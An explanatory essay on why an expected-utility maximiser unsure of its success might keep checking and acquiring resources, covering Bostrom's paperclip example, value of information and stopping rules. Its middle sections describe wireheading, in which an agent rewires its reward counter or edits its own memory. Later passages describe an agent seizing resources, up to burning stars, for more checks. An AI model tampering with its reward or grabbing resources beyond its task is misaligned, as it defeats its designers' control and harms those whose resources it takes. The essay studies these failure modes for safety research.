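# Why an agent unsure of its own reward may keep spending resources on checks

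## Utility, probability and three kinds of doubt about reward

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the best average result, as measured by its own preferences. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked when such an agent would stop working. An agent that has finished a task can seldom be certain of it. If further checking has no downside under its preferences, even a tiny remaining chance of failure may give it a reason to keep using energy, materials and computing time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), using the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips.

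### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) writes it as u: S → ℝ, a function from the set S of possible states of the environment to the real numbers. Each state is one combination of properties, including those of the agent itself. Most decision theorists today treat the numbers only as a record of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, so they need not measure pleasure or any other feeling.

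An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it needs probabilities as well as utilities. The relevant probabilities here are credences, which are the probabilities an agent gives to claims, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Some theorists prefer to interpret probability as objective chance, but credence suits the paperclip case better because once the clips are made, whether they meet the specification is settled, and the only remaining uncertainty is the agent's.

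The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent takes action A. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, being wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser takes the umbrella.

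If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, not just their order. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which action is best, so the choice of zero point and unit doesn't matter.

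### A goal that can be fully met

Suppose the paperclip agent's utility is 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise. This is a bounded goal, meaning a goal that can be fully met, so that utility has a ceiling. A 33rd paperclip adds nothing. Because one of the two outcomes has a utility of zero, the formula shrinks:

EU(A) = P(32 good clips | A) × 1 + P(not 32 good clips | A) × 0 = P(32 good clips | A)

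If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, the agent's expected utility is its credence that the goal is met, given what it does next. The agent would make the same choices if success had a utility of a million, because with only two outcomes, any utility function that ranks success above failure is the same function stretched and shifted.

Now let the agent finish its batch and hold a credence of 0.999 that all 32 clips are good. The remaining 0.001 is its residual doubt. If it stops, its expected utility is 0.999. Alternatively, it can go through the batch once more and replace any bad clip it finds. If this procedure would put right nine out of ten of the cases in which something is wrong, and would never spoil a good batch, it removes 0.0009 of the doubt and brings expected utility to 0.9999. A maximiser with no better use for its time therefore inspects the batch. The gain is less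 than a thousandth of the total, but the rule "take the action with the highest expected utility" contains no threshold below which a difference stops counting. (The gain also depends on the agent being able to act on what it finds, which the theory of the value of information makes exact.)

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, whose job is to fill a cauldron. The broom's score is bounded, since it does not earn a point for every bucket it pours. But a broom that assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full, and has resources to spare, will look for ways to use them to raise that probability, and it can keep approaching the maximum score without ever reaching it.

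Soares also notes that a real program could not evaluate every available action, so it would pick the best one it found in the time it had. The strict maximiser is an idealisation, useful because its choices follow from its utilities and credences alone.

### Indifference to resources

The paperclip agent's utility function has no term for steel, electricity or time. A world with 32 good clips has utility 1 whether the warehouse is full or empty. If emptying the warehouse raises the probability of success by one part in a million, the agent empties it, because using the resources does not reduce its utility. Writers on this subject sometimes describe such an agent as "burning" resources, which wrongly suggests that it values waste.

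Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it optimises over, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Whoever built the system may care a good deal about one of those other variables.

An agent's indifference to resources is clearest when two options tie. Suppose two inspections are equally reliable, but one uses a gram of steel and the other uses a tonne. If the agent has no further use for the steel, the inspections have equal expected utility and the theory permits either. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau break such ties between the actions of idealised learning agents by a fixed ordering, regardless of how many resources each action uses. More often the agent will have a further use for the steel, since steel saved today could go towards another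 inspection tomorrow. An agent can therefore conserve resources for a while without placing any value on having them left at the end.

A designer can give an agent a reason to conserve resources by penalizing their use. In the example world of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), the agent loses 0.1 units of reward each turn. If each inspection carried a similar penalty, the paperclip agent would decline the inspection that gains it 0.0009.

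### What utility can depend on

"Utility 1 if there are 32 good paperclips" is a statement about the world, but many artificial agents work with a reward signal instead. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, an agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. The reward signal is the input through which the agent receives this reward, and it is distinct from the state of the world that the reward is meant to track. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes intended rewards, which encourage the task the designer has in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent actually receives.

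An agent's utility can depend on the world, on the reward signal, or on its own credence that it has succeeded. Suppose the agent has made 31 good clips and one bad one. A counter on the bench sends the agent a reward of 1 whenever it registers 32 good clips and 0 otherwise. The agent can replace the bad clip, rewire the counter, or edit its own memory.

| What the agent does | Utility if it depends on the world | Utility if it depends on the signal | Utility if it depends on credence |
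|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the bad clip | 1 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Rewires the counter to send 1 whatever is on the bench | 0 | 1 | Still low, because the agent remembers the rewiring |
| Edits its memory so that it becomes certain of success | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewiring the counter and editing the memory are both forms of wireheading, which means raising the reward signal, or one's own credence of success, without bringing about what it is meant to track. (Some authors keep the word for tampering with the reward alone.)

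The expected utility of an agent that cares about the world can equal its credence as a number, so it is easy to confuse this agent with one that cares about the credence itself. The two differ in how they compare plans. An agent that cares about the world rates every plan with the beliefs it holds while planning. By those beliefs, editing its memory would leave the bad clip where it is and gain nothing. An agent that cares about its future credence, whatever the source of that credence, gives the same plan the highest rating. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that have rewards computed from beliefs but would have no reason to alter their own predictive model, because they judge the future by the model they have now.

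Defining utility over states of the world is not enough to rule out wireheading, because a reward signal is itself a physical event in the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a utility function on world states that measures the reward the agent receives. This function reaches its maximum in states where a delusion holds the reward at 1. Whether a utility function favors wireheading therefore depends on which features of the state it measures.

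A bounded goal does not settle the matter either. Ring and Orseau define a goal-seeking agent whose utility is 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. This agent is much like the paperclip agent, except that its utility function takes only the agent's observations as input. The equivalent goal for the paperclip agent would be "my camera shows 32 good clips", which a well-made photograph in front of the lens would satisfy.

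A utility function can also be about more than one thing. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which classifies agents by what their utility functions are about, gives the example of people who value both the state of their environment and their own happiness.

### Three doubts an agent can have

An agent can have a perfectly clear utility function and still doubt whether it has reached its goal, because it is unsure of the facts. The paperclip agent may have miscounted, or one clip may have a crack too fine for its camera to detect. Even an agent built to care only about the world has this doubt, because it knows the world only through its observations and the model it builds from them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such a model is always an approximation, since the agent has a limited history of observations and limited computing resources.

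An agent can also be unsure what its reward function rewards, even when the facts are plain. It can see that clip number 32 is plastic and not know whether plastic clips count. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes an agent that moves around a grid without knowing whether it is supposed to become a banker or a doctor. Money has a reward of 10 under the banker function, and a stethoscope has a reward of 1 under the doctor function. Until the agent asks one of its parents, it gives each function a probability of 1/2. Ignoring the penalty for each turn, the expected reward is then 5 for the money and 0.5 for the stethoscope. Even if the agent is certain that it has the money, it still gives a probability of 1/2 to having received no reward for it.

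Everitt and colleagues represent this doubt with a hidden parameter. The agent has a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It never observes the true one directly and can only infer it from the states, actions and rewards it has seen.

Soares's broom could have both doubts about the same cauldron. It might fetch more water on the off chance that the cauldron leaks, which is a doubt about the facts, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim, which is a doubt about what the score rewards. The behaviour is the same, but different evidence would settle each doubt. A dry floor would be some evidence that the cauldron doesn't leak, but it wouldn't help settle what "full" means.

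The remaining doubt is whether the reward signal is genuine and will last. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with a bug in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination when it is somewhere else. Ring and Orseau generalise such faults into a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs before they reach it.

For an agent that cares about the world, doubt about its reward signal limits how sure it can become that it has succeeded. Suppose the paperclip agent's only evidence is the reward of 1 from its counter. It assigns probability 0.99 to the counter working, in which case there are certainly 32 good clips, and 0.01 to the counter being stuck at 1, in which case a good batch has probability 0.5. The agent's probability of success is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. A thousand more readings from the same counter would not change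 this, because a stuck counter would produce them just as reliably as a working one. To become more certain, the agent has to examine the counter or count the clips some other way.

An agent whose utility is the signal itself has reason to care whether the signal will last, but not whether it is genuine. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent adds up its reward over a fixed number of future steps. If the reward is 1 at each of 100 steps and the signal has a 0.001 chance per step of failing permanently, the agent expects a total of about 95.1. Cutting the chance of failure to 0.0001 raises the expected total to about 99.5, so the agent can gain by protecting the signal even when it is already at its maximum.

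Doubt about the signal can also overlap with doubt about the reward function. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from its observations. A person sends it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may infer that the person was pleased with the state of the world, or with the sending of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues find that no observation can refute the second reading, because every reward the agent receives fits both.

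## The thought experiment of the agent that never stops checking

Doubt about plain facts is enough to keep a maximiser working, even if it knows exactly what its goal is and has no interest in its reward signal. Bostrom argues in his 2012 paper that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to acquire resources, and in a footnote he uses the point about doubt to extend this to a goal that looks too small to need many.

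### From 32 paperclips to a million

In the footnote, an expected-utility maximiser has already built its 32 paperclips. It can still use extra resources to verify that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and to correct any problems. It can then run another batch of tests, and another. Bostrom grants that the benefit of each further test falls steeply, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility. The tests themselves might take little more than a microscope and some electricity, but there is no obvious limit to the resources the agent could acquire to improve them.

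The conclusion that the agent could pursue unlimited resources depends on there being "no relevant cost to the agent" of doing so. Bostrom mainly has in mind a superintelligence without serious rivals, for which acquiring more resources becomes steadily easier. Once it has launched a single self-replicating space probe, for example, the copies could settle much of the observable universe with little further effort from the agent. He adds that an agent with poorer technology, or one competing with others of similar power, may use more resources on expansion than it gains.

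In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raises the number to a million paperclips and points out that the agent's senses give it only uncertain evidence of having made them. It might have hallucinated making them, or its memories of doing so might be false. A sensible Bayesian agent, meaning one that revises its credences by the rules of probability, would therefore never give failure a probability of exactly zero. Bostrom concludes that continuing to act, including by building more infrastructure, would quite possibly always have a higher expected utility than halting. He makes an exception for agents with a special kind of motivation system and for goals that penalise plans with very wide effects on the world. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher reports a further step in which the agent builds a huge computer to clarify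 its thinking, in case it has failed in some obscure way.

Bostrom calls the general pattern "infrastructure profusion", a term that also covers agents that want as many paperclips as possible. The narrower term "over-verification problem" refers to the case in which the agent has probably already succeeded and spends its resources making sure.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises:

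1. However much the agent checks, some residual doubt remains.
2. Some action open to the agent would lower that doubt.
3. If a check finds a fault, the agent can correct it.
4. The agent loses nothing else that it values by checking.

When all four conditions hold, a maximiser always has a better option than stopping. Any of them can fail, and how the agent's behaviour then changes depends on which one does.

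### Why evidence leaves some doubt

The claim that residual doubt never reaches zero follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence. Let S be success, F failure and E the evidence from a check:

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / [P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | S) × P(S)]

If the agent starts with some doubt, P(F) is above zero. If the evidence could also turn up after a failure, P(E | F) is above zero too. Their product is then positive, so some doubt remains after the check. Swapping S and F shows that bad news cannot make the agent certain of failure if the news could also turn up after a success. More checks do not change this, because each one starts with the positive doubt left by the last.

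Suppose the paperclip agent still sees a 0.001 probability that it has failed, so the odds of success are 999 to 1. Its inspection always passes a good batch and passes a faulty one a tenth of the time, and the errors of different inspections are independent. Each pass then multiplies the odds by ten. After ten passes the odds are about ten trillion to one, and an eleventh pass would still improve them.

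The agent's doubt would fall to zero only if it had evidence that could not occur after a failure. Hallucinations and false memories rule out such evidence because they are failures that fit any evidence at all. Even the agent's record of ten successful inspections is a memory, which could be false. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observes that any agent embedded in the physical world risks memory corruption. Even when such an agent works out a simple correlation between its past actions and observations, the result depends on an assumed probability that its memory is reliable. The same work describes agents that act only if they can prove that the action achieves their goal. If the goal concerns the environment, the proof still depends on prior probabilities, which the agent assumes before it has any evidence.

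If an agent instead starts with a probability of exactly zero for failure, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero. *JFK was not assassinated*, an essay on agents with altered probabilities, imagines an agent that gives zero probability to President Kennedy ever having been assassinated. Put in charge of his security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service agents home beforehand, and no evidence afterwards would have changed its mind. A paperclip agent equally certain about its batch would skip even the first inspection, and seeing a bent clip would not make it less certain.

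Rounding can make the agent certain by accident. A computer that stores the credence of success in the usual 64-bit format would round it to exactly 1 after fourteen of the passes described above. The agent would then lose its reason to keep checking, though the batch would be no better. A program that stored the doubt instead of the credence would avoid this for a long time, because the format can represent numbers much closer to 0 than it can to 1.

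Even if the agent were completely certain, it would not have to stop checking. Its expected utility would already be at its maximum, so any action that left the clips intact would score the same as doing nothing.

### Doubting a calculation

Mathematics looks like an exception, since no event could change the digits of pi. Suppose an agent's only goal is to write down the first ten digits, and it has written 3.141592653. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no doubt about the digits.

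A physical agent has to find the digits by running a program on a machine. The program may have a bug, a hardware fault may flip a bit, or the agent may misread the output. Whether the calculation was correct is therefore an empirical question, and the agent's evidence about it is as fallible as its evidence about paperclips. The agent can repeat the calculation with a different formula, then on a different machine, and then build more machines. If two results disagree, it can investigate and correct a digit.

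An agent that gave a mathematical truth a probability below 1 would break the rules of probability, and a bookmaker could offer it bets that lose money whatever happens. Bostrom notes that an agent that does not expect to meet such bookmakers may have little to gain from removing every inconsistency of this kind. The checking argument does not depend on the inconsistency, because an agent that was certain of the digits of pi could still doubt whether it had written them down correctly.

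*Superintelligence* has its own mathematical example, which Danaher mentions in the IEET commentary. An agent whose task is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, turns the solar system into "computronium", matter optimized for computation. That agent might need an enormous computer just to find an answer. A modern computer can calculate ten digits of pi almost instantly, so nearly all the resources that the agent calculating them uses beyond that are due to its doubt.

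### Doubt that no test can lower

The possibilities that keep doubt above zero are also the hardest to test. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is hallucinating so completely that every inspection seems to pass. Even ten thousand inspections would leave that probability about the same, just as the agent would learn nothing new from more readings of a counter that might be stuck. If this were the only doubt left and the agent could do nothing about it, another inspection would be useless.

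The argument therefore needs doubt that the agent can always reduce but never eliminate. Bostrom's huge computer makes some sense here, because an agent that suspects its own mind may learn more by examining its thinking than by measuring the paperclips again. Some hallucinations leave traces, such as two records that disagree or a result that a separately built machine fails to reproduce, but a hallucination that matched success in every observable detail would leave none. An agent with spare resources might still build a better reasoner in case it could think of a test, but nobody can say with any confidence how likely that is.

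Danaher, in the IEET commentary, is unsure what to make of this part of Bostrom's case. It involves so many remote possibilities that it is hard to say how likely one must be before it counts. He allows that Bostrom may be right to take them seriously, since things that seem outlandish now might become probable once a very advanced AI exists. The formal argument does not resolve this, because it shows only that some doubt remains. The claim that the agent will always find a way to reduce that doubt is much stronger.

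### Faults that cannot be put right

Suppose the agent has shipped its clips to a place where it can watch them through a camera but can never replace them. Its credence in success is 0.999, and a camera inspection would catch nine out of ten faulty batches and never reject a good one. With probability 0.0009, the inspection finds a fault and the agent's credence drops to 0. With probability 0.9991, the batch passes and the credence rises to about 0.9999. The probability-weighted average of these two credences is 0.999, the same as the agent's credence before the inspection.

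The same holds for any test whose reliability the agent judges correctly. Before looking, the agent cannot expect the result to raise its credence on average. An inspection helps the agent only if it can act on the result, so with no replacement possible, the camera is useless.

Summaries of the argument tend to leave out corrective action. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes an agent that has apparently made ten paperclips and for which trying to become more certain is always more valuable than stopping. Bostrom's footnote does mention corrective action, though only in parentheses.

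An agent with ample resources might retrieve the clips. To rule out correction, the thought experiment would have to involve an irreversible failure, such as a missed deadline.

### What checking can cost

Even when steel and electricity are plentiful, an agent may have reason to stop checking, because checking can endanger the goal itself. Suppose each inspection has a one-in-a-million chance of bending a good clip without the agent noticing. While the agent's remaining doubt is one in a thousand, this risk hardly matters. Once the doubt has fallen to one in ten million, another inspection can remove at most that much doubt but adds a risk about ten times as large. A maximiser would then leave the clips alone, though it might keep trying to develop a gentler test.

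The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources. An agent that takes over a power station to run its tests may provoke somebody into destroying the paperclips. When further tests can add only a tiny gain, even an unlikely side effect can outweigh it. In his version, Bostrom avoids this problem by assuming that checking has no relevant downside for the agent. That assumption is more plausible for a superintelligence without rivals than for a weaker agent.

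Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources at a constant exponential rate, so that the later they arrive, the less they are worth to it now. This does not necessarily make the agent stop expanding, because the discount applies equally to the resources it will spend on later probes. A probe that is worth sending without the discount can therefore still be worth sending with it.

### "At least" and "exactly"

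The passage about Bayesian agents in *Superintelligence* ends with the agent making more paperclips to reduce the probability that it has fallen short of a million. This makes sense if the goal is at least a million, because an extra clip does no harm and may replace a bad one. But if the goal is exactly a million, an extra clip can make an agent that had met the goal overshoot it.

An example with 32 clips shows the difference. Suppose each clip has a 0.999 probability of being good, independently of the others, and the agent inspects none of them.

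| Clips made | Probability of at least 32 good clips | Probability of exactly 32 good clips |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 33 | 99.95% | 3.2% |
| 34 | 99.9994% | 0.05% |

Two spare clips help the "at least" agent more than many inspections would, and it never has to find out which clip was bad. But the spares protect it only against faults that affect clips independently. If the agent has misread the specification, the spares will be wrong in the same way, and if it is hallucinating, they may not exist. It still has to run checks to reduce these doubts.

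The "exactly" agent can't guard against a shortfall by making extra clips. It has to count and measure, and it also has to check for any clip that it made and forgot. Asking for an exact number therefore removes the incentive to overproduce but leaves the incentive to check, and may even strengthen it.

A range falls between the two, such as Danaher's example in the IEET commentary of a goal of 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. An agent could aim for the middle of the range, where a miscount of a hundred thousand would make no difference. It would then have little reason to count again, but it could still be unsure whether the paperclips were real.

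### Why people stop

People do not behave like this. Someone who has locked the front door may try the handle once, but does not hire a locksmith to check the lock and then a second to check the first one's work.

The simplest explanation for why people stop checking is that they have other things to do. Rechecking takes time from work, friends or sleep, which they also value. Some human goals also conflict directly with using up every resource on checks. Someone who wants a forest to survive will not burn it to power a slightly better test of something else. On this account, people could be expected-utility maximisers and still stop, because they do not meet the condition that checking takes away nothing else they value.

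A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* gives a different explanation, drawn from the economist Herbert Simon. People "satisfice", meaning they accept a good enough solution and move on to the next problem. The commenter adds that people have many small goals which they never combine into a single measure, and that a sensibly designed artificial mind would not either. Another participant replies that natural selection made human minds messy, but that someone writing a mind from scratch could simply give it one utility function.

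Everyday behaviour does not show which explanation is right. A better test would be a person with one task, unlimited time and no other wishes. This person would keep checking if people stop only because they have other goals, but a satisficer would stop once the result was good enough. Either way, the human example does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which is about agents that maximise and have nothing else to lose. It does suggest that such agents may be unlike any mind people have met so far.

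The paperclip agent has no desire for power. It acquires resources only because they might help it find a bad clip. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objects that AI disaster stories project a dominating, "alpha-male" psychology onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. His complaint is fair about some stories, but it doesn't apply to this agent. Bostrom agrees with him that a high level of intelligence does not determine an agent's goals.

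Giving an artificial agent several goals would not necessarily make it stop checking the way people do. Suppose it wants 32 paperclips, a stapled report and a full pot of coffee. It can finish all three in an afternoon, but it will still have a little doubt about each. None of these goals needs the world's spare steel and electricity, so the agent can use them to keep checking the clips, the staple and the coffee.

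## When one more check is worth its cost

Even with spare steel and electricity, the paperclip agent has a reason to check its batch again only if the check would do some good. Decision theory measures that good as the value of information, and statistics has a theory of when to stop collecting evidence. Together they give a short rule for deciding whether to check again.

### The value of information

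The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with a piece of evidence than without it. Write a for an action, s for a state of the world and e for a possible result of the check. An agent that decides at once has to choose one action for every case:

EU(decide now) = max over a of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

An agent that checks first can choose a different action for each result:

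EU(check first) = Σ P(e) × [max over a of Σ P(s | e) × U(a, s)]

The outer sum in the second formula runs over results, and the other sums run over states. The value of the information is the second quantity minus the first.

Suppose the paperclip agent has a residual doubt of 1%, success has a utility of 1, and the agent can repair any fault it finds but no others. Leaving the batch alone has an expected utility of 0.99. A perfect inspection, followed by a repair if necessary, raises this to 1, so the inspection is worth 0.01. No other inspection of the same batch can be worth more, because a check can at most remove all the doubt.

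In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a racehorse. One gambler knows only that the champion jockey will ride the horse, and another knows this and much more. Each can work out a correct probability of a win from what he knows, and the puzzle is why the second gambler's probability is the better one to bet on. Good answered that acting on more evidence has an expected utility at least as high. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also proved a similar result in a note he never published.

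The proof compares the two formulas above, which differ only in where the maximum is taken. Ahmed and Salow use a tax analogy to explain it in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or it can pick the best regime for each state separately. The separate regimes do at least as well in every state, and therefore overall. Similarly, an agent that has seen a result can always take the action it would have taken anyway, and sometimes it can do better. The gain is zero if the same action would be best whatever the result.

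### What Good's theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" excludes every cost in money, time or opportunity, and that the only relevant costs are those the agent itself recognises. So an inspection that melts down a steelworks can be free for an agent whose utility function has no term for steel, as long as the agent has no better use for the steelworks.

The theorem also assumes that checking something does not change it. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. A paperclip agent that tested each clip by bending it until it snapped would likewise destroy what it was checking.

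Skyrms adds that the agent must expect to respond sensibly to the evidence. One of his examples is a prisoner who believes his captor is about to make him draw the opposite conclusion from whatever he observes. A paperclip agent that suspected its repair program of swapping good clips for bad ones would have a similar reason not to start an inspection.

Knowledge must also be neither good nor bad in itself. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. The information is free, but it would spoil the novel. In another case, a predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window, and the chooser expects to do better by not looking. Bostrom likewise notes that the standard model leaves out agents whose thinking is visible to others.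 An agent making paperclips with no other agents around has neither problem, but one whose rivals could predict its inspections might.

Real instruments rarely deliver certainty, but the theorem still largely holds. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, such as a blurred photograph that makes a crack seem more likely but not certain.

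Ahmed and Salow describe a harder case. A clock has one hand and sixty unmarked positions, and someone who glances at it can locate the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, it could be at 52, 53 or 54 as far as they can tell. Two of these are even, so the glance supports "even", which is false. A glance supports the wrong answer at every other position too. Anyone who could pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if it wins would buy the losing bet after looking, so they would do better not to look.

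The clock example assumes that a person can receive evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is, which is disputed. Somebody who knew that the glance had narrowed the possible positions to exactly 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. An agent that reads and records a definite number from a gauge is in that better position, because it can allow for the gauge's known errors. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that the theorem is a truism, but only a weak reason to expect the paperclip agent to refuse a free inspection.

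### Wald's theory of when to stop

When gathering evidence uses resources, an agent has to decide how much to gather. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how this question came up during the Second World War. The US Navy was testing two projectile designs in paired firings to find out which was better. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, at 1,000 for example. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not turn this objection into a method, so they took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

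Wald's solution was sequential analysis, in which the results so far determine whether to collect more. After each firing the Navy can choose design A, choose design B, or fire again. Let p be the Navy's credence that A is better, L_A the loss from choosing A wrongly, L_B the loss from choosing B wrongly, and c the cost of another firing. The lowest expected loss from this point on, J(p), satisfies

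J(p) = min{(1 − p) × L_A, p × L_B, c + E[J(p′)]}

where p′ is the credence after the next firing. The first two terms are the expected losses from stopping now with one design or the other. The third is the price of a firing plus the expected loss from then on, assuming the Navy continues to choose well. Equations of this form, which define the value of a situation through the situations it can lead to, are known as Bellman equations.

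The solution is a pair of credence thresholds. Above the upper one the Navy chooses A, below the lower one it chooses B, and in between it fires again. A higher cost per firing brings the thresholds closer together, so the Navy decides on less evidence. As the cost approaches zero, the thresholds move towards 0 and 1, which no finite series of noisy firings can reach.

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave the method its name in statistics, the sequential probability ratio test. The test tracks the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, and stops when that ratio passes a fixed upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

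### A rule for the next check

Proofreading is a closer match to the paperclip agent than the Navy's firings are, because a proofreader also corrects the faults found, whereas the firings don't alter either design. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of stopping, describes a version in which each reading of a manuscript has a fixed cost, and so does each misprint that remains at the end. The proofreader compares stopping now with reading once more and then stopping. The comparison favours stopping once the number of misprints the next reading is expected to find is no greater than the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a missed misprint.

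The same comparison works for the paperclip agent. Let d be its residual doubt and V the utility at stake, which is the difference in utility between success and failure. Let f be the chance that a check finds an existing fault and the agent then repairs it, and let c be the cost of the check in utility. Counting failure as zero, stopping now is worth

(1 − d) × V

If the check never harms a good batch, checking once and then stopping is worth

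(1 − d) × V + d × f × V − c

The difference between them is the net value of the check:

Net value = d × f × V − c

Another check is worth making if the remaining probability of a fault, times the chance that the check leads to its repair, times the utility at stake, is greater than the utility lost by spending resources on the check.

The cost c is measured in utility, not in steel or electricity, and includes any risk that the check will spoil a good batch.

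*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives several examples in which looking only one check ahead misleads an agent. Looking one check ahead is safe in what the chapter calls monotone problems, where an agent that finds it should stop would still find so after any further checks, whatever they showed (the proof also needs some technical conditions). Proofreading is monotone if each reading is expected to find no more misprints than the one before. The paperclip agent's problem is also monotone if each check uses the same positive amount of resources and the checks' errors are independent, because each clean check lowers the agent's doubt and makes the next check less valuable.

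### Four checks, ten checks or no end

Suppose the agent begins with a doubt of 1%. Each check finds an existing fault with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm. Repair is free and certain. If the first check finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a new doubt of

0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.001009

Each further clean check divides the doubt by about ten. The table gives the doubt in millionths and the gain from the next check in millionths of the goal's value.

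| Clean checks so far | Residual doubt | Gain from the next check, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 908 |
| 2 | 101 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 9.09 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.909 |
| 9 | 0.0000101 | 0.00000909 |
| 10 | 0.00000101 | 0.000000909 |

If a check costs one millionth of the goal's value, the fourth is worth about nine times its price and the fifth slightly less than its price. The agent therefore stops after four clean checks. If the cost is one million-millionth, it stops after ten. If the cost is zero, it never stops, because the gain shrinks without ever reaching zero. (An agent that finds a fault can stop sooner, since in this example the repair leaves it certain of success.)

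Cutting the cost of each check by a factor of a million adds only six checks. Even at a cost of one part in 10^100, the agent would stop after 98 clean checks. Any constant cost, however small, ends the checking, usually quite soon, so low costs alone can't explain why an agent would check forever.

The agent can keep checking even if each check uses some resources, as long as the amount keeps falling. Suppose the first check uses resources worth one millionth of the goal's value, and each later check uses a tenth as much as the one before. The gains fall at about the same rate, so every check is worth roughly 9,000 times the resources it uses, and the agent never stops. All the checks together use less than 1.2 millionths of the goal's value. Bostrom's superintelligence, for which resources become steadily easier to acquire, could be in this position.

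*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* includes a model in which the number of misprints in a manuscript follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. With an average of 0.01 misprints and a 0.9 chance of catching each one, the rule again gives four readings at a cost ratio of one millionth and ten at one trillionth. But the proofreader makes all of these readings even after finding a misprint, because in this model finding one gives no information about how many are left. A paperclip agent that thought several clips might be faulty would likewise keep checking after its first repair.

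When checks are free, whether a best plan exists also depends on what counts as success. If the goal is to have 32 good clips on the bench, the agent can meet it while it continues to inspect them. If the goal is to deliver them to a customer, and there is no deadline, any plan to check a fixed number of times and then deliver is worse than a plan with one more check. But an agent that checks forever delivers nothing, so no plan is best. An agent that always looks one step ahead will keep choosing another check and never deliver, which is the worst outcome. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* notes the same outcome in problems where the one-step rule always recommends continuing and the payoff comes only on stopping.

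### Burning and hoarding

When c is zero, the net value of a check is d × f × V, however much matter or energy it uses. If burning a star gave the agent one chance in a billion billion of catching a remaining fault, burning it would have a higher expected utility than halting.

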